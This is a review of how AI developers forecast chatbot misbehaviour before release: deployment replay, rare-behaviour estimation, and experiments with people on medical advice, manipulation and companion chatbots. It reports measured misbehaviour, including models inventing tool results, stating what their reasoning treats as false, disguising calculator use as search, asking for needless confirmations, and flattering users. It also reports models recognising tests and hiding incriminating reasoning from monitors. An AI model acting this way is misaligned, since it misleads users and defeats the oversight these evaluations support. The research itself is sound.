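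Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even last month's rates would correlate strongly with this month's.

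A fairer test compares simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Simulation did no better overall. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference well within what chance could produce. A few behaviours largely determined the average, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
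|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results would have been very useful, because it correctly predicted a threefold rise that anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. The forecast for browser use, a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. Bad luck in sampling does not explain the error, because the team had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's time in use. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 should have produced about 70 cases in that sample, while a rate of 1.7 would have produced three or four.

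Simulation gave a more accurate forecast than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably stress the large changes, since developers most need to know about these. But using the old rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

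The comparison with difficult prompts has a similar weakness. The final analysis favoured simulation for 6 of 9 behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047. However, this analysis includes a correction for a mistake that the team found after seeing the outcomes, and the team does not treat the result as confirmatory. The original forecasts, made before release, gave a p-value of 0.13.

### Where the errors came from

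A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the replay differs from the real service. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any remaining error must come mostly from the replay. Replay error was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated replies through different software from the live service, and it has since fixed this.

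That factor of 2.5 roughly indicates how much performative prediction matters here. Conversations with the old model were a tolerable guide to conversations with the new one, probably because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products with mostly the same users. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a model with very different abilities.

Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more from week to week under one model than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. The variation suggests that a developer should sample its most recent conversations, and that a forecast for one fortnight may be wrong for the next even if the method works perfectly.

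### Finding failures that nobody listed

Developers can estimate how often a model will misbehave in a particular way only if they think to measure that behaviour. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The past conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own replies. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the audit with hindsight.

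Noticing a new kind of failure also takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, these assumptions gave a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure above that threshold.

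### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, and the test will then make it look safer than it is. Replay also helps avoid this problem, which may matter more as models improve.

To see how easily a model could tell tests from real use, the team gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each one. It labelled 98.9–100% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

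A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. These appeared in 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 26.8% of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Simulation seems to remove most of the clues that a conversation is a test. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also shown that the model behaves differently when it notices these clues. However, an automated monitor judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in the conventional tests.

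Graders also rely on the chain of thought to detect some kinds of deception, so a forecast can show less misbehaviour simply because a model's reasoning has become less revealing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports, in the same document, that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other tests in the document also point to better behaviour.

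### When the model can act

Replay becomes harder when a model can search the web, edit files or send messages. Researchers often can't recreate the exact state of those systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding conversations by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of that conversation, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some online services.

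Another model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this same judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

Smaller companies use simulation more modestly. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them, with made-up responses from the bank's systems. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses the simulations to reject bad candidates but still relies on live tests with customers to decide what to release. This limited use seems sensible,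 since nobody has checked the simulation's forecasts.

### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has since changed how it reports forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes that passed its statistical test. The test was lenient, since one comparison in ten would pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

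The replay itself had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But the company couldn't check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method too much. The main advantage of these forecasts is that they can be publicly shown to be wrong, but that requires a developer to keep the old method running long enough to score them.

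Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time (versus 50% for guessing). That accuracy is useful to someone with no better data, but it is weak support for a decision about a single release.

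Sheahan and Carroll found that its errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours that involve tools or long tasks than for other behaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such data provide little evidence of how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

### Failures too rare to sample

All of these methods count failures in a sample, so they can't measure failures too rare to appear in it. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate rarer failures, researchers need more information from each message than whether a single reply was good or bad.

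In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts on the elicitation probability, the chance that a given message draws a given behaviour from the model. For example, to test whether a chatbot claims to have eaten at a restaurant, a tester could send it the message "Is the lasagne there any good?" 10,000 times. If the chatbot claims in three replies to have tried the lasagne, the elicitation probability of that message is about 0.0003, and a tester who sent it only once would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

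Most messages have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. As people send more messages, the highest probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that one test message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while the number of messages grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the forecast continues as follows.

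| Number of messages | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

In mathematical terms, if Q(n) is the value that only one message in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Taking the logarithm again turns this into a straight line:

log(−log Q(n)) = b − k log n

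Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the right. They take the idea from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. With only ten points, small differences can change the forecast substantially. If the exponent in the example shrank by a tenth each time instead of a quarter, the highest value among 100,000 messages would be about 0.4% instead of 2.1%.

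The individual probabilities can also be combined to give the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once, if each message gets one reply:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a million messages each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behaviour, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63%, even though no single message stands out as dangerous.

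Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by using 100 to 1,000 messages to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The main test concerned replies that a safe model should refuse to give. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In one setting, with 900 messages predicting 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate than to underestimate, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values.

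Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test that sampled many full replies from one model, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In another test, closer to ordinary use, the team wrote 100,000 sets of operator instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test has made the bad answer more likely than the good one, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points compared with 18.

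Measuring small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computing. In April, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published a cheaper way that uses importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample replies from this altered version, and give each reply a weight to correct for the change:

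weight = probability of the reply from the original model / probability of the reply from the altered model

Suppose the original chatbot claims to have eaten the lasagne in one of every 10,000 replies, and the altered one does so in one of every ten. In 500 replies, the altered chatbot makes the claim about 50 times. If each of those 50 replies is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original, each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000, which matches the original chatbot's actual rate. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original chatbot instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

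The method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, although the team tested only 20 questions for each. It requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside testers usually don't.

Using the more efficient estimates, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the probability of a bad reply by several orders of magnitude. They had a language model rephrase about 300 requests that a model should refuse, in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case the probability went from about one in eight million to 28%. A tester who tries one version of a question may therefore learn little about the others. This is a good reason to sample real messages, which contain the wordings people actually use.

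The same study used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split probably put versions of the same request in both. Jones and colleagues forecast over a much wider range, up to 1,000 times the number of messages tested. Going from 1,000 test messages to a billion real ones would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Neither study examined what happens when users start sending different kinds of messages.

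### The missing user

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. Suppose a user shares a business plan and the new model points out a flaw that the old one would have ignored. The reply looks good to a grader. But the user might then argue, and a sycophantic model might give in and praise the plan, which the simulation would miss. Past conversations do include users arguing with a chatbot, but those users were arguing with the old model about its own replies. The new model has to continue from messages it might never have written. This matters because a chatbot's earlier messages can strongly influence its later ones, as the chat logs of people with delusions suggested.

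In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This gives some reassurance that simulating one reply is enough for the 20 behaviours they tracked, all of which a grader could judge from a single reply. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that develops over a long exchange. Simulating such an exchange also requires a simulated user, whose reactions may not match a real person's.

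Forecasts from past conversations can also miss failures with new users. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations with existing users, and its release adds a voice feature that attracts people who have never used a chatbot. If these new users account for 1% of conversations and the model fails in 5% of theirs, the overall rate is about 60 per 100,000. Replaying old conversations would still give a forecast of 10 per 100,000. Testing more of them would not help, because none came from the new users.

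The same method could measure good behaviour, which matters just as much to a release decision. A developer could count how often the new model correctly answers questions the old one got wrong, or helps with reasonable requests the old one refused. OpenAI notes that simulation could estimate any property of a model in use, but its study tracked only misbehaviour. Benefits may be harder to grade, since the grader has to know the right answer, and often only the user can tell whether a reply was useful.

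Even an accurate forecast predicts only how often a behaviour occurs. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. Those 32 replies could have gone to 32 people who ignored them, or to one lonely person who read them all in a week. The rate would be the same in both cases, but the harm would probably be very different.

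## Experiments with people in a single session

A forecast of a model's replies leaves out what people do after reading them. To study that, researchers give volunteers a task, let some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results. This tests the person and the model together. The person decides what to ask, which details to mention and how much of the answer to believe, so the two together can do much worse than the model alone. They can also do better if the person catches the model's mistakes.

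Standard tests don't involve people, and researchers who study human-computer interaction have three objections to relying on them. The tests are static, so they miss effects that build up over a conversation, such as emotional dependence. They also assume one kind of user, although a novice and an expert ask different things and may get different answers. Finally, they may not measure what they claim to. A test can count how often a model uses manipulative language, but not whether anyone changed their mind. This last objection is the most serious for a release decision, because longer conversations and more varied prompts would not fix the problem. Static tests are still useful, because if an experiment showed that a certain kind of reply misleads people, a static test could then count such replies with little effort.

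HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interactive Evaluation), published by Lee and colleagues in 2022, was an early framework for testing a person and a model together. The researchers recorded the whole interaction as well as the final result, and asked users about their experience. People used four language models for five kinds of task, including crosswords and summarising. The models that scored better without a user did not always work better with one.

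### Ten medical scenarios

The gap can be very large in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK a written description of a patient and asked them to act as if they were that patient at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

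The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to how often people chose the correct action. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for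 random guessing.

The control group makes this result useful for a release decision because it shows what people would have done without the chatbot. A study that compared the chatbots only with random guessing would have found a benefit. People's choice of action deserves more weight than whether they named a relevant condition, because it matters more to a patient's health. The scoring of conditions also favoured people who listed more of them, since an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. The chatbots had no detectable effect on people's choice of action.

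### Where the right answer got lost

In 100 typical conversations, a model given the full description would have found a relevant condition about 95 times. In the transcripts, the chatbot mentioned one about 69 times per 100 conversations, and the participant's final answer included one no more than 34 times.

The drop from 95 to 69 happened partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not their exact location or how often they occurred. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding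 around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger drop, from 69 to 34, happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking conditions at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate. The participants were not entirely to blame, since they had no medical training and about two thirds of the suggestions were wrong.

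These two problems need different remedies. A chatbot can ask for the missing details, but it must also explain which possibility is most likely or most dangerous, and why. Simply persuading people to trust chatbots more could backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each completed 16 rounds of decisions with a model's help. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

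### Can anything replace the people?

Experiments with people are slower than automated tests but need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for the final sample, and collected the data in just under eight weeks. The doctors' time and the software would have added to the cost. For a developer that releases a new model every few months, the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

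The team therefore checked whether cheaper methods would have predicted the results. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models scored higher on these questions than the people using them did on the scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Exam scores also had little relation to which scenarios people found hard.

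The other method was to use simulated users. The tester gives a language model the role of a patient, some facts and a goal, and a program passes messages between this model and the chatbot until the simulated patient is ready to answer. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations with the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people did.

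The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's success, and their success at choosing the right action was only weakly related. With GPT-4o, real people did about 33 percentage points better at choosing the action on a scenario where every simulated patient succeeded than on one where they all failed (a slope of 0.33). This could help a tester tell easy scenarios from hard ones, but the slopes for the other two models were smaller and less certain.

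These differences probably arise because a language model playing a patient reports its symptoms clearly and reads every reply to the end. More recently, researchers have tried to simulate less ideal users. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, kept their simulated patient's replies to 80 tokens and had it answer only what the chatbot asked. They also inserted unsafe plans, such as going to sleep despite dangerous symptoms, at fixed points to see whether the chatbot would object. Other researchers base simulated users on demographic profiles or on long interviews with real people.

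These changes make the conversations look more realistic, but showing that the simulation predicts what people will do requires running the same test with people and comparing the results. Without that comparison, a developer can't rely on the simulated users' success rate to estimate how well real users will do. Simulated users are still useful for finding failures, especially in situations too dangerous to try with volunteers.

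### Trying to change people's minds

Another worry is that models will manipulate people into taking up bad suggestions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or exaggerated fears.

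Each participant first gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious. The researchers then assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read cards that favoured one side.
- **Persuasion.** They had a conversation of at least five turns with the model, which had instructions to argue for one side without deceiving them.
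- **Manipulation.** They had the same kind of conversation, but the model's instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or invest part of a small bonus. The paper reports most effects as odds ratios, which are hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome was. The underlying counts give the following percentages for people who started on the opposite side and switched to the one being promoted.

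| | Cards | Persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where it was more effective than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The model affected people's actions less than their opinions. In finance, 62% of people in the manipulation condition invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. About 40% signed the policy petition, compared with 34%. The model had no significant effect on donations to a political cause or on either action in the health experiments.

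The comparison with cards can't show that manipulation caused these effects, because people who talk to a model can also ask it questions and tend to pay attention for longer. It is better to compare the two groups that talked to the model. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two groups were about equally likely to change their minds. Health was the only topic where the instructions made a significant difference to how many people did so. This supports the objection that counting manipulative replies is a poor way to measure their effect.

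The counts are also uncertain. A language model identified the tactics, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Counts were much higher with simulated participants than with real ones, even though the team had varied the simulated participants' expertise and resistance to persuasion. In the simulations, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative tactic with the instructions to manipulate and 22.3% did without them. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, though the order of the two conditions was the same.

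Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A developer that tests only British and American volunteers could therefore misjudge the effect elsewhere.

For a release decision, the main limitation is that the model was instructed to persuade people. The experiment shows what the model can do with those instructions, but not how often anyone would give them or how it behaves without them. The stakes were also a few dollars at most. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so they didn't test whether the changes would last or what covert persuasion would do over eight weeks.

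### With the model and without it

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a general measure of how much a model helps people to do dangerous things:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

People in the comparison group can use ordinary tools such as search engines. In a third condition the model works alone, which shows whether the person contributes anything. Since researchers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, they would use safe tasks that require similar skills. The same ratio can measure benefits. In the medical experiment, U was about 0.7 for naming a relevant condition and close to 1 for choosing an action. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, so a developer also needs the original percentages. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues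 treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. But with a small sample, it could be chance. If 30 people all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. To avoid repeating the experiment for every new model, the paper suggests predicting U from benchmark scores. The medical results are a reason to doubt that this would work without checking the predictions against new experiments.

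### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with better ones. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* also objects that participants acted out illnesses from a script, so they may not have communicated as sick people would, and that the researchers connected to the models through a programming interface instead of using the ordinary consumer products. Someone in real pain knows more about it than a script can convey and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but fear and exhaustion could make them worse at describing their symptoms and reading the reply.

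These objections don't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, which worked from the same scripts. They do make it uncertain whether the result applies to current chatbots and real patients. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine, but say it is unclear whether people will get better results from them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment with 2026 models.

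Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial registry entry, describes a trial in China that compared the DeepSeek models with search engines in 6,360 people. Those in the chatbot group answered a medical question unaided, and again after using the model. No results appear to have been published. The trial also excludes people who answer "don't know", which could hide some cases where a tool failed to help.

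Newer models might help by asking for the details that people leave out. Hua and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with scripted messages from four imaginary patients and one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three useful questions, so the models often asked questions and gave advice in the same message. A patient who stopped reading after the advice might miss the questions.

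The models' questions also missed important facts. One imaginary patient began by writing "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and later revealed having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a potentially life-threatening combination. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions before giving advice, the early advice disappeared from all 12 conversations, but only one model asked about illness or medication at that point. The test used four scripts and no real users, so it demonstrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

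The evidence that interviewing people helps is better. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a Gemini-based chatbot. Four versions interviewed people about their symptoms, and the fifth let them lead the conversation. The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average. The researchers could judge accuracy only for the minority of participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, by checking whether the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included it.

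The participants described their own symptoms, so the objection about scripts does not apply. However, the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people concluded from them. In the medical experiment, most of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, and a list of five possibilities might be even harder for a patient to use than a list of two.

In another experiment with real patients, people did report benefits. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them choose questions for the doctor. The control group used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions. Afterwards,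 73.8% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1% of the control group.

Clinicians who reviewed a sample of completed conversations also preferred the structured version, rating the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of cases, compared with 50.6% for the control chatbot. But their ratings had no significant correlation with the patients' own, so a developer who relied only on expert reviewers would have learned little about which patients felt better prepared.

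Because both groups used a chatbot, the experiment shows that better instructions helped, but not that people were better off with a chatbot than without one. The groups may also have become less comparable after random assignment. The researchers excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or otherwise ineligible, which left 46% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 37% of those with the control. Only about half of the remaining conversations had a completed survey. People who felt better prepared also may not have had better appointments. The researchers surveyed people again two weeks later about their appointments, but received responses for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

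## Experiments that follow people for weeks

One session can show how a chatbot affects someone that day, but the effect may be different after twenty sessions. The novelty can wear off, or the person may start to rely on the chatbot. Time spent with it also replaces other activities, such as sleep or seeing friends. Some effects fade or reverse. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an early study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven five-minute chats with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked the bot less as time went on, told it less about themselves, and did not come to see it as a friend.

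### A dial for friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied what happens when people talk every weekday to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They trained a steering vector for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weights model. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, in this case to make its replies warmer. They adjusted the warmth by multiplying the vector by a number, λ. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, expresses emotions and takes a personal interest in the user, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used these three settings, as well as λ = −0.5 and λ = 0.5.

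The team could have instructed a model to be friendly, but users can undo such instructions by asking for a different style, and a randomised trial works only if people keep getting the version they were assigned. In simulated conversations, these requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, but moved strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. However, increasing the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

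The main study recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dial setting, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session. In a second study, 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered another survey about a month later.

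### Less enjoyment, more attachment

After the first session, people rated the friendlier models (λ above 0) as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones (λ below 0) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. A test that stopped after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the friendlier models and half from people warming to the colder ones. People found both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

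To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues asked people at the end of each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those with friendlier models scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster for the friendlier ones, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. However, most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it is hard to tell how much of it was deepening attachment and how much was an ordinary reaction to something ending.

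The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told people that the servers would shut down and let them either spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in the study with a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye in that study. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the difference could partly reflect who joined each one and who stayed. Within the four-week study, where assignment was random, people said goodbye to the friendlier models no more often on average than to the colder ones.

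Some effects appeared only after repeated conversations. After four weeks, people who used friendlier models were 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future and 5 points more likely to say that AI is actually conscious. In the single-conversation study, friendliness had no detectable effect on either answer a month later. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. However, in the five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

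Because the friendliness dial had five settings, Kirk and colleagues could draw a dose-response curve, which plots an outcome against the size of the dose, as in a drug trial. Both enjoyment and attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the model too warm. A developer that tested only the default and the friendliest setting could have missed the setting with the largest effect.

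The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming friendlier. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, which is below the peak. If other models affect people as the steered Llama did, a modest further increase in friendliness would probably make users more attached.

### One extra person in 23

The averages could hide people who kept wanting the chatbot while enjoying it less. To look for them, the researchers fitted two trends for each participant, one for enjoyment and one for sadness when the week's conversations ended. For 23.0% of people, enjoyment fell while sadness rose, which the paper describes as a sign of dependency forming. The paper then reports how much friendlier models increased this pattern, using a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm:

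NNH = 1 / (risk with friendlier models − risk with colder models)

The number needed to harm was 23, so the risk was about 4.3 percentage points higher with the friendlier models. Given the other figures in the paper, that means a risk of about 25% rather than 21%. In a group of 23 people, about five would show the pattern with a colder model and six with a friendlier one. When the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier model and people who discussed politics with a colder one, the number needed to harm was 11.

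The pattern depends only on the direction of the two trends, so these figures are not rates of addiction. Someone whose enjoyment fell from 80 to 75 while their sadness rose from 10 to 15 would count as showing it, but someone whose enjoyment rose from 60 to 65 would not, even though they enjoyed the chatbot less throughout. Friendlier models started with higher ratings and so had further to fall, which probably explains part of the difference. The estimate is also imprecise, since its one-sided p-value of 0.025 implies a 95% range from almost no effect to about one extra person in 12.

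The evidence on health is more precise. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social connection before and after the four weeks. Friendlier models had no detectable effect on emotional health. The 95% interval extended 0.05 standard deviations either side of zero, which rules out all but a very small average effect, though some people could have improved while others got worse. Friendlier models improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

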